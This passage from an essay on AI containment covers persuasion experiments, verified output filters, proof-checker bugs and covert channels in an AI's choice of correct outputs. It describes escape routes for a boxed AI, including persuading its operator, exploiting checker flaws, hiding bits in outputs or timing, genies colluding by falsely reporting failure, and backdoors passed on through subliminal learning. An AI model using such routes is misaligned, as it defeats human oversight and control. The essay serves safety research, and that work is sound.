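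So people will often give an AI more access than it needs, although these users wanted a website built and had not firmly committed to refusing. The warnings helped a great deal, but the AI still succeeded in nearly a third of cases. They also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate dropped by 8.6 points.

The same researchers simulated a version of the boxing scenario with language models in both roles. A model confined to a sealed environment tried to convince its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. This was one of 14 simulated scenarios, which also included hiring and sales. Across all of them, the hostile model succeeded 34.7% of the time without warnings and 12.3% with them. Success ranged from under 10% to over 90% depending on the scenario and the models, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often the confined model succeeded. Wachowiak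 and colleagues also found that no single model was a good stand-in for human participants.

### A rising trend or a ceiling

The evidence for a trend is that AI systems have beaten increasingly skilled human persuaders. In 2021, an AI system built for debating could not match professional debaters. By 2025, a general-purpose model was beating survey-takers who were paid to persuade, and a year later such models were beating world champions. In the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Newer training added more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. These results don't suggest that AI persuasion is limited to human skill.

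There may still be a limit to how far people can be persuaded. The 2025 study cites theories of communication that predict one, and extra claims do seem to have diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 for each doubling. If that rate held, another ten points would take more than 500 claims in a single conversation, which few people would read. This is an extrapolation from one comparison, and a cleverer AI might find a method that doesn't depend on the number of claims. But the methods researchers have measured don't seem capable of giving an AI control over someone's mind.

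The trend in these experiments supports the persuasion objection when the human gatekeeper is open to argument. Such a gatekeeper is in much the same position as the participants, and current models are already better than the best human persuaders at changing such people's minds. The experiments don't prove the objection for a gatekeeper who is firmly committed to refusing. A better test would pay participants a substantial sum to keep an AI in its box, warn them about what it will try, and let a current model talk to them for several hours.

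## How a machine-checked release works

In all the persuasion experiments, somebody read what the AI wrote. Verified filters are for AI systems whose writing might be too dangerous to read. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post from around the start of 2025, that the approach addresses AI systems that are "potentially no longer safe to interact with directly" because they may be able to model and exploit human psychology. These systems may also be able to copy themselves out of a laboratory's computers or do research without human help. Ammann also sets an upper limit, excluding any AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

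### From proof-carrying code to Guaranteed Safe AI

Necula's proof-carrying code addresses a small version of the boxing problem, in which a computer must decide whether to run a program from an untrusted source. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only their own memory. It then uses the program's instructions to generate a statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy, and checks that the accompanying proof establishes exactly that statement. If somebody tampers with the program in transit, the statement usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

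Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing such code into four jobs: discovering a suitable algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want humans, with AI assistance, to keep control of the specification and AI to do most of the rest, but they don't allow any AI to write the proof checker.

Their reason for taking people out of the release decision is close to the persuasion objection. They think highly capable AI systems could probably manipulate humans through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so any small group with the power to cause a catastrophe becomes a target. One of their examples is nuclear launch, which depends on military personnel following the rules in classified manuals. They would have tamper-resistant hardware enforce the conditions instead.

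Necula's policies concerned only what happens inside a computer. A rule that a drone must not hit anyone also concerns the drone's surroundings, which is why *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds a world model. It defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one whose world model, specification and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee, on three conditions:

- The specification encodes the risks that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
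- The verifier guarantees, relative to the world model, that the AI system satisfies the specification.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of including too many possibilities.

This definition covers more than verified filters. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or only an assurance that an estimate would become correct with unlimited computing time. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and an outright proof of safety qualifies. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check themselves.

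For boxing, level 10 would be a step backwards, because somebody would again be reading text written by the AI. This would reopen a human channel, a route by which the AI's output can change what a person believes or decides. According to the paper, a formal proof doesn't need level 10, because people have to understand only the checker.

The first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme sets out a plan for building this architecture. In Dalrymple's plan, some AI systems help experts build mathematical models and specifications, others search for proofs, and a training process adapts a powerful AI model into a neural network that is easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expected neural networks to be too messy to verify and wanted ordinary code as the final product. Teams of humans audit the mathematical models, because all the proofs depend on them. A typical certificate would show that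 if a system meets condition A now, the probability of result B at some later time lies within a stated range.

In its simplest form, a verified filter works as follows:

1. People write the world model and the specification in a formal language.
2. The AI searches for an output that meets the specification, and for a certificate that proves it.
3. The filter inserts the output into the specification to produce the exact statement that the certificate must prove. The AI doesn't get to choose this statement.
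4. The proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate.
5. If the checker accepts it, the filter releases the output without the certificate. Otherwise nothing leaves the box, though the AI may try again.

### A controller that the filter can check

Suppose that an AI has to design a controller for a chemical reactor. Let x be the number of degrees by which the reactor is above or below its target temperature. The reaction speeds up when it is warm and slows down when it is cool, so any deviation grows by a tenth every minute unless something corrects it. The controller can change the temperature by an amount u, through heating or cooling. Variations in the ingredients add a disturbance w, which is never more than one degree in either direction. The world model is then

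x′ = 1.1x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 1,

where x′ is the deviation one minute later. According to the specification, if |x| starts at 5 or less, it must never exceed 5. The AI may propose only a controller of the form u = −kx, which corrects the temperature in proportion to the deviation. Its entire output is therefore the number k.

Substituting the controller into the world model gives

x′ = (1.1 − k)x + w.

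In the worst case, the reactor is already five degrees off target and the disturbance pushes it further out. The deviation a minute later is then 5|1.1 − k| + 1. The specification requires this to be no more than 5, so

|1.1 − k| ≤ 0.8,

and every k from 0.3 to 1.9 passes.

An inequality covering one minute is enough, because a reactor that ends one minute within five degrees of its target starts the next within five degrees, and the same argument applies for as long as the reactor runs. The condition is also exact, because if k lies outside the range, a reactor that starts five degrees off target can break the limit within a single minute.

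| k | Largest possible deviation after one minute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5 degrees | Rejected |
| 0.3 | 5 degrees | Accepted |
| 1.1 | 1 degree | Accepted |
| 1.9 | 5 degrees | Accepted |
| 2.0 | 5.5 degrees | Rejected |

The certificate for an accepted k is a few lines of algebra. It is a simple case of a barrier certificate, one of the kinds Dalrymple lists. A barrier certificate describes a boundary between safe and unsafe states and proves that the system can never cross it from the safe side. Here the boundary is a deviation of five degrees. For a power grid with thousands of variables, finding a boundary that works could be extremely hard, and Dalrymple wants to hand this work to AI.

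Ordinary testing could easily miss the fault in k = 0.2, which the algebra reveals at once. A reactor that starts on target breaks the limit only if the disturbance pushes at nearly full strength in the same direction for about seven minutes, and that might not happen in thousands of random trials.

This calculation does not depend on the AI's intentions. If the world model is right, the worst a hostile AI can do to the reactor is choose a poor controller from the accepted range. With k = 0.3, a steady disturbance can push the temperature almost five degrees off target and hold it there, whereas k = 1.1 keeps it within one degree after the first minute. With k = 1.9, the temperature can swing from one side of the target to the other every minute. If that would wear out the equipment, the specification should have forbidden it. The AI could also use its choice of k to send a small message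 to anyone who sees the number.

### What if the world model is wrong?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that its proofs are about a model and not about the world. In the reactor example, suppose deviations really grow by 20% a minute instead of 10%. The controller with k = 0.3 passed the check, but it can now let the temperature drift 5.5 degrees off target. The proof is still correct, but only for a reactor whose deviations grow by 10% a minute.

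Ammann accepts that models are never perfect but argues that they don't have to be exact. A model can be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything the real system might do and perhaps some things it never would. If the engineers know only that deviations grow by between 0% and 20% a minute, they can require the proof to hold for every rate in that range. The accepted range of k then shrinks slightly, to between 0.4 and 1.8, and any k within it is safe whatever the true rate is.

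A more cautious check rejects more good controllers. If the growth rate is 10% but disturbances might reach two degrees, only values from 0.5 to 1.7 pass. At five degrees, only 1.1 passes, and above five degrees nothing does. Ammann gives a biological example of the same trade-off. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one might check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would avoid simulating a whole human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

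Even a conservative model might leave something out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accounts for this with a simple bound. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The bound falls as the number of steps grows, which is a reason to approve a controller for a limited time and then check it again.

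Designers can also have a separate program, called a monitor, compare the running system with the model's predictions. If the two diverge, control passes to a simpler and more cautious backup. In the reactor, the backup could be the controller with k = 1.1. The main controller could then be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the filter checks each of its decisions. Before each adjustment u, the filter would test whether |1.1x + u| ≤ 4, which leaves one degree for the disturbance. If the test failed, the filter would use the backup. Ammann describes a more flexible design in which the main controller only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover.

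Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* but doesn't believe the paper's core claims. In the comments under Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and argued that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second argument is weak, because a proof can be flawless while its assumptions about the world are false, and the monitor is there to catch those. The first is harder to answer. An overapproximation for the reactor takes one line, but that is no evidence that anyone can write one for a city's electricity supply, let alone for human behaviour. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project, which would be much better evidence than further argument.

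### Programs that no checker can settle

The check on the reactor always gives an answer, because it only compares a number with two limits. But if the AI may submit any program, no checking procedure can always give the right answer. Some researchers have concluded from this that containing a superintelligence is impossible.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly in every case. For any program T, one can build a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, harms people. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem. Therefore no such detector can exist. Rice's theorem extends this to every property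 of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

People still raise the objection. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has statements that can be neither proved nor disproved in it.

These theorems are correct, but a verified filter doesn't attempt what they rule out. The control procedure that Alfonseca and colleagues prove impossible would have to run a program if and only if the program is harmless. A verified filter only has to ensure that everything it releases meets the specification, even if some harmless programs are refused. It can refuse the program built from T without determining whether T stops, because no proof came with it. It can likewise refuse any statement that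 Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input. That is a good argument against trying to verify the superintelligence itself. But a verified filter examines only the output, and its builders can restrict that output as much as they like, even to a single number. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that problems such as epidemics and poverty can't be handled within such restrictions. If so, the restrictions would limit what a verified filter is useful for without making it less safe.

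A filter that refuses everything without a proof will refuse some good outputs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves that this is unavoidable. For any sound checker, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a certificate, the program would do the forbidden thing and the checker would have been wrong. So a sound checker never accepts one, and the program searches forever without doing anything forbidden. The program is safe, but the filter has to refuse it. Every sound checker fails to certify infinitely many safe programs like this.

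A less contrived example is a program that tests even numbers greater than 2 in turn and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper came out in November 2026. The filter would have to refuse the program until somebody supplied a proof.

The paper's simulations suggest that, for ordinary programs, a filter would rarely lose useful outputs because of undecidability itself. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, sound methods could certify 98.2% as either safe or unsafe. Crude rules lose far more. One such rule accepts a system only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. Among small systems that can be classified exactly, this rule accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of those with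 five. These systems are tiny and artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about real controllers, but they suggest that the quality of the proof methods matters more than the theoretical limit.

An engineer who knows that a program will need a proof can write it in a way that makes the proof easy, and so can an AI. A hostile AI could write programs that no checker can prove safe or unsafe, but the filter would refuse them. Linux already uses a filter of this kind. Its eBPF system lets users add small programs to the operating system's core, and a verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

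Real computers have finite memory, which removes the problem in principle but not in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. However, a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them. For 300 bits, enough to store about 40 letters, that is roughly 10⁹⁰ steps. A filter may therefore refuse a safe program simply because finding the proof would take too long.

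### One proof for every possible action

The reactor filter doesn't need a new certificate for each k. Its builders could prove once that every value from 0.3 to 1.9 is safe, and then write a program that releases only numbers in that range. If they also proved that no input can make the program release anything else, the AI would never have to prove anything.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. An agent acts through an agentic framework, which is ordinary software that turns the AI's replies into operations such as reading a file or calling another program. The proof models the AI as a procedure with no code that can return any value of the permitted type at any step. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, must prove that the framework follows its policy for every such value. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training,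 intelligence or goals, so it applies equally to a much more capable AI.

The method was tested on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface that allows four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. If the agent asks for a password file outside that folder, the framework won't read it.

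The proof uses two models of the framework, an abstract one and a detailed one that describes how the framework operates. Dafny proves that no sequence of actions in the abstract model can break the policy. It also proves that each step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the abstract one, and that safety in the abstract model carries over to the detailed one. By induction, the detailed model never breaks the policy, however long the agent runs.

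Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs. Moon and Varshney ran their system four times on two example agents, and Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per part. A model that could see the framework's code might write a specification that merely described the code, so they hid the code from the model while it worked out the safety properties. They also tested whether each proof would fail after deliberate sabotage, as a meaningful proof should.

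The sabotage tests and Dafny both missed one serious failure. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let a model see the code. The standard template for safety properties didn't fit the second agent, and this model left the relevant field empty. The safety condition then applied to an empty list, so it was true whatever the agent did, and Dafny accepted a valid proof of it. This is an extreme case of a specification gap, a difference between a specification and what its writers meant. Who writes the specification is therefore as important as who writes the proof.

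Moon and Varshney acknowledge limits to the guarantee. It covers only effects that pass through the framework. If the AI can reach the network by another route, or exploit a fault in the operating system or the hardware, the proof doesn't apply, so they recommend adding conventional isolation. The guarantee also weakens as the list of actions broadens. If the framework let the agent run any command on the computer, the proof would guarantee almost nothing.

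Most importantly for boxing, the method doesn't examine the meaning of what the AI writes. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness, manipulation and resistance to persuasion outside its scope. If the approved tools include one that sends messages to an engineer, the proof can establish that nobody else receives them, but not what they will persuade the engineer to do. A narrow interface protects people from persuasion only if no permitted action sends free text to a reader.

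### When the checker is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the proof checker works. The checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to mean what people think it means. For PocketFlow, the trusted base includes the policy, the correspondence between the models and the running software, and Dafny's verifier and compiler, but not the AI.

Proof checkers have had serious bugs. The developers of Coq (now called Rocq), a widely used system for computer-checked proofs, keep a public list of critical bugs, several of which made it possible to prove a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an AI that found such a bug could certify any output. Mathematicians seldom run into these bugs by accident and have no reason to exploit them, but a hostile AI in a box would, so a checker's good record in mathematics is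 only limited reassurance.

One remedy is to keep the trusted part of the software small. The program that finds a proof may be enormous and full of clever shortcuts, but it has to write out the proof in full, and a short program called the kernel then checks every step. If a bug in the larger program produces a bad proof, the kernel will reject it, so only the kernel needs to be free of errors. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for a system called Metamath that has just 300 lines of Python and can handle any proof in standard set theory. A few people could read all of it in an afternoon, and because it was written by humans, reading it wouldn't expose them to anything from the AI.

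Dafny instead uses an automatic solver and normally accepts its answers without having a small kernel check them. This is convenient for engineers but requires trusting much more code. For a filter facing a superintelligence, a full proof checked by a small kernel would be safer.

Another remedy is to use several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, and to release an output only if all of them accept the same certificate. This is like requiring a committee of human gatekeepers to agree, except that one checker can't persuade another. The checkers may still share some faults, though. Checkers for the same logic would share any error in the logic itself, and their programmers might misread an ambiguous manual in the same way.

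Dalrymple's thesis calls for a checker that is itself formally verified. This helps, but another program has to check the proof that the checker is correct, so people eventually still have to read a short piece of code and decide whether it is right.

A sound kernel isn't enough if the filter around it has flaws. The filter has to check that the certificate proves the required statement about this particular output, and that the AI hasn't added an axiom of its own. It also has to safely read a file written by a hostile system. Malicious documents have often taken over the programs that open them, and a malicious certificate might do the same to a badly written checker. The AI would then escape through a security flaw, without proving anything or persuading anyone.

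The hardware is part of the trusted base too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that has its own proofs of correct behaviour and erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. Designing such hardware would require an accurate model of the physical device and of every attack it might face, which is far more to get right than 300 lines of Python.

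## How much a correct output can still say

Even if the checker, its logic and the hardware all work perfectly, the AI chooses which correct output to send. Most problems have many correct answers, and a hostile AI could pick the one whose wording, length or digits have the effect it wants on whoever sees them.

Christiano raised this problem in December 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a follow-up to his post on encrypted boxes. He imagined a genie that is far cleverer than all human scientists and engineers and wants to destroy civilisation. It is trapped in a bottle with a filter that its owner can set to block every message except a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano worried that a valid proof could still contain an encoded threat that tricks the owner into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts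 the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. One participant in the discussion described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Christiano's schemes try to remove the AI's freedom to choose among correct outputs.

His example has since become real. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. The rewritten proof establishes the same five theorems as the original,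 with identical statements (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

A filter that required only a proof of those theorems would accept all three versions, although the longest has more than 200 times as many lines as the shortest. Even the shortest could carry 76,000 bits if its author made one harmless either-or choice on each line, such as which of two names to give a variable. That is about 9,500 characters of ordinary text, or several pages. There is no reason to think that these proofs hide anything, but a checker would accept them even if they did.

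### Counting the choices

Residual freedom is the choice left to the AI among all the outputs that the specification accepts, measured in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number. If the specification accepts N different outputs, and the AI can also decline to answer, then an observer can see N + 1 different outcomes. One release therefore carries at most

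log₂(N + 1) bits.

Intelligence doesn't raise this limit, because a superintelligence can choose among the outcomes more cleverly than a person could but can't create more of them.

The filter for the reactor in the previous section accepts any controller setting k from 0.3 to 1.9. If the AI states k to two decimal places, it has 161 choices and can convey about 7.3 bits. With four decimal places, it has 16,001 choices and can convey about 14 bits. The two extra digits make almost no difference to the reactor, but they nearly double what the AI can convey.

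The engineers could instead ask for the k that minimises the worst deviation one minute later. Only k = 1.1 does this, so the AI can either give that answer or decline.

Code leaves far more freedom. Programmers write comments in their code to explain it to each other, and the computer ignores them, so a specification of what the program does doesn't limit what the comments contain. A comment of 100 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard (counting the space), can carry 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits.

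| What the AI may send | Acceptable outputs | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| The k that minimises the worst deviation | 1 | 1 bit |
| k to one decimal place | 17 | 4.2 bits |
| k to two decimal places | 161 | 7.3 bits |
| k to four decimal places | 16,001 | 14 bits |
| One 100-character comment | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |

The formula holds only if the release time is fixed. Christiano's filter accepts messages during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten. If it reported as soon as the genie answered, an observer with a stopwatch could tell which of 600 seconds the answer came in, so even if only one answer were permitted, its timing would carry about 9.2 bits. The filter also has to treat all failures alike, because an error message that explains a rejection gives the AI more outcomes to choose from.

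Small amounts of information also add up over repeated outputs. An AI that supplied a new k to two decimal places every day for a year could convey nearly 2,700 bits, or about 335 characters. The neural network from the previous section adjusts the reactor every minute. If it sets the temperature change to the nearest hundredth of a degree, the filter accepts about 800 choices each time, all of them safe for the reactor. Over a day, the network could convey nearly 14,000 bits, or about 1,700 characters, to anyone who reads the log.

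### One bit at a time

Christiano's most cautious proposal is to release one bit and discard the proof. The genie gives its proof to the filter, and the owner learns only whether it is valid. The genie can't fake a "yes", because the filter outputs "yes" only if the proof is correct.

A one-bit filter withholds the proof itself, including the ideas mathematicians want to learn from it. When a participant asked what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add to assuming it, another answered that proving such a statement usually requires understanding deeper structures. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, made great progress on a broader conjecture. In 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities likewise looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. The first version of Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, is 164 pages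 long and dated the day after the release.

Christiano noticed that a series of yes-or-no answers can recover a whole solution. The owner puts each question to a new genie. The owner first asks whether the genie can find a solution one digit long, then two digits long, and so on until the answer is "yes". The owner then works out the digits in order by asking whether a solution of that length begins with particular digits.

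Suppose that solutions are strings of zeros and ones, and that the acceptable ones are 0110, 1001 and 10110. The genies report that they can't find a solution of length one, two or three, but can find one of length four. The next genie reports that a solution of that length begins with 0. The answers for 00 and 010 are both no, so the solution must begin with 011, and the eighth question confirms that it is 0110. The owner now has the shortest solution, and the first in order among those of equal length. The genies had no choice over which solution this was, even if they preferred 10110.

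This takes two questions for every digit, so Christiano also described a faster method for long solutions. The owner adds random constraints, each ruling out about half of all possible answers, until only one acceptable answer is likely to remain. Seven such constraints would leave about one of the 161 reactor controllers. By searching for the right length and then for the right number of constraints, the owner could extract a proof a trillion digits long with about 80 questions. The last genie sends a complete message, but only one message should be able to pass.

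The result is a random acceptable answer instead of a hand-picked one. This helps only if most acceptable answers are harmless. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, so a random cure would be nearly as bad as one chosen by an enemy.

### The genies might cooperate

Both methods also depend on the genies being honest when they say they have no solution. A filter can confirm that a genie has found a solution, but it can't distinguish a genie that failed from one that withheld its solution. Christiano therefore relied on incentives. Each genie wants to be released from the bottle more than it wants to harm humanity, and the owner destroys any genie that doesn't produce a solution. For a real AI, he suggested a system that cares only about whether somebody presses its reward button before its punishment button.

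Participants objected that the genies might cooperate without communicating. Each could work out that the others were in the same position and arrive at the same plan. One suggested plan was to wait for the first proof, in order, that contains some harmful message to humanity. Some genies would have to report failure and be destroyed, but a later one might escape and reward them or pursue a compromise between all their goals.

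Christiano replied that a genie concerned only with its own fate has nothing to gain from such a sacrifice. His critics answered that if the genies value control of the world at all, they will coordinate to get it. He came to agree that his argument had a gap, because it needed a proof that a rational agent would behave in a particular way, and nobody knew how to prove even simple statements of that kind. For example, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if it shows restraint. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all.

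In the example with three solutions, if the genies all prefer 10110, those asked about length four can claim to have found nothing, and the owner ends up with 10110. The faster method fails in the same way. If the genies claim failure whenever there are more than three constraints, about 20 of the 161 controllers still pass, and the last genie can choose among them.

The objection does not affect the one-bit filter, because if the owner asks a single question and never sees the proof, the AI can convey only one bit, whatever its motives. Problems arise when the owner combines many such answers and trusts the AI's reasons for saying no.

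### Proving that there is only one answer

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replaces the incentive with a second proof. The AI has to prove that its output meets the specification and that no other output does. It can then only supply the one correct answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit, and the filter works without anyone having to trust the AI.

For the reactor, the uniqueness proof takes one line of algebra. Some larger engineering problems are also suitable because their costs form a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. Uniqueness is much harder to prove for most proofs and programs. A participant in the 2010 discussion had suggested something similar: the genie would prove that its solution was the shortest, and the filter would release the solution but not that proof. Christiano doubted this was feasible. He thought 100 smart people might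 prove the Riemann hypothesis in 100 years, but he didn't think they could prove that their proof was the shortest.

In principle, a computer could test every shorter string and confirm that none is a proof. Another participant thought this would become completely impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ strings. That many strings would cover proofs of up to 70 bits, less than nine characters of text.

Requiring a unique answer can also make a design worse. A controller with k = 1.1 keeps the reactor closest to its target, but one with a smaller k would use less heating and cooling and might be cheaper to run. To get a unique answer, somebody has to decide in advance what counts as best, including how to settle ties.

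Where uniqueness is too demanding, Ammann suggests limiting the entropy of the AI's choice of solution. Entropy is the average information a choice conveys, and an average can be misleading when the AI is hostile. Suppose an AI gives the same standard answer 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise sends one of a million different messages. The entropy of its choice is only about 0.03 bits, but each departure from the standard answer can carry nearly 20 bits. A safer rule limits how many different outputs can pass. The reactor filter could do this by rounding k to one decimal place before checking it, which would leave 17 choices and about 4.2 bits.

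A filter for code can remove many choices that don't affect what the program does. It can delete the comments, rename the variables v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance, apply a standard layout, and sort any functions whose order doesn't matter. Ten such functions can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so sorting alone can remove nearly 22 bits of information.

Deleting comments and names removes the parts of a program that people can read most easily, so it limits persuasion more than the number of bits removed suggests. But engineers use the same parts to understand and repair the code, and without them they would have to work out what it does. The AI could also still choose which method the program uses. No procedure can convert all programs that behave alike into one standard version, because comparing the standard versions would then settle whether any two programs behave alike,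 which Rice's theorem rules out. The filter could avoid showing anyone the code by installing the program directly. But if the program displays text to its users, the AI could reach them through that text.

### How many bits can a person safely receive?

Nearly every useful arrangement leaves the AI at least one bit per release, so somebody has to decide how many bits are safe. A commenter on Ammann's post who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis strongly expected the approach to fail against AI systems able to exploit human psychology, unless the plan was either to avoid building such systems or to use them only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers. The commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which would have to cover everything a person might do in response to a message.

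Another participant proposed a very simple model, which assumes that people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. The proposal limits each use of the AI to one bit and the total to N uses. This doesn't require a theory of psychology. The model only has to be right about short messages, because it makes no prediction about how people react to longer ones, and a filter can count bits without any information about the reader. Ammann's position is compatible with this. The post describes Guaranteed Safe AI as less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and as unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

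The difficulty is that nobody knows a safe value of N, as the participant who proposed the limit acknowledged. They added several complications:

- A thousand hostile bits in one minute are probably more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, so there should be different limits for different periods.
- The AI might send extra information through the time or energy it takes to answer.
- Researchers who inspect the AI's internal workings might read a message hidden there.
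- If separate AIs can coordinate, the limit has to cover all of them together.
- Drugs and diseases also affect people's minds, so separate proofs have to cover the physical environment.

The persuasion experiments give a rough idea of which values of N are too high. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with human debaters, an AI held to messages of about 50 words kept most of its persuasive effect. English text is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per letter, so a message of that length contains something like 250 bits. A conversation of a few such messages can change opinions. A limit of several thousand bits would therefore be too high if the bits arrived as readable text. The same limit might be very cautious if they arrived as the digits of k, because a reader would need to know or guess a code to find a message in a number like 1.37.

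It's much harder to show that a smaller limit is safe. The participant who proposed N suggested using the first few bits to find higher safe values of N, but if the AI supplied those values, it would be helping to set its own limit. They also suggested exposing volunteers to the bits and then killing or freezing them. Even that would test only the AI that wrote the messages, so a volunteer who resisted 100 bits from a weak AI would tell us little about 100 bits from a superintelligence.

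The case for limiting an AI's output is strongest when the AI can only answer or decline, because engineers can consider both outcomes in advance and decide what to do in each case. They can't do that for every possible comment in a program.

### Readers that aren't people

Limiting what people read doesn't limit what other AI systems read. Since 2025, researchers have found that a language model can pick up traits from training data that looks ordinary to people. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts credit Cloud and colleagues with discovering this effect, called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers the teacher produces. The student becomes more likely to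 name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

These experiments resemble a filter with a very weak specification. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, asked teachers for exactly ten two-digit numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. Each accepted reply could carry about 66 bits, so the 100,000 replies used to train each student could carry about 6.6 million. An AI that sent only the reactor's k, to two decimal places, would need roughly 900,000 releases to convey as much.

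Amjith and colleagues used models that process images as well as text. After training on numbers alone, 53 of 56 student models represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like their teacher's favourite subject. When a student of a cat-loving teacher interpreted prompts for an image generator, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and artistic styles barely came through in the images. The signal was crude in other ways too. Students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher, compared with 8% for the untrained model.

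More complicated behaviour can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. This is a harmless backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the others. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

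Both results overstate what could leave a box, because the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible number as well as from the numbers themselves. A verified filter would release only the output. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment without the probabilities, they needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. The share of trigger prompts that the student answered in French peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

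Ordinary written answers can be more efficient. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student model trained on the text of those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a version of the experiment that changed fewer parts of both models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for animals passed through data from eight further kinds of task, though the strength varied a great deal. In summaries, a preference for whales almost always came through, while one for giraffes never did.

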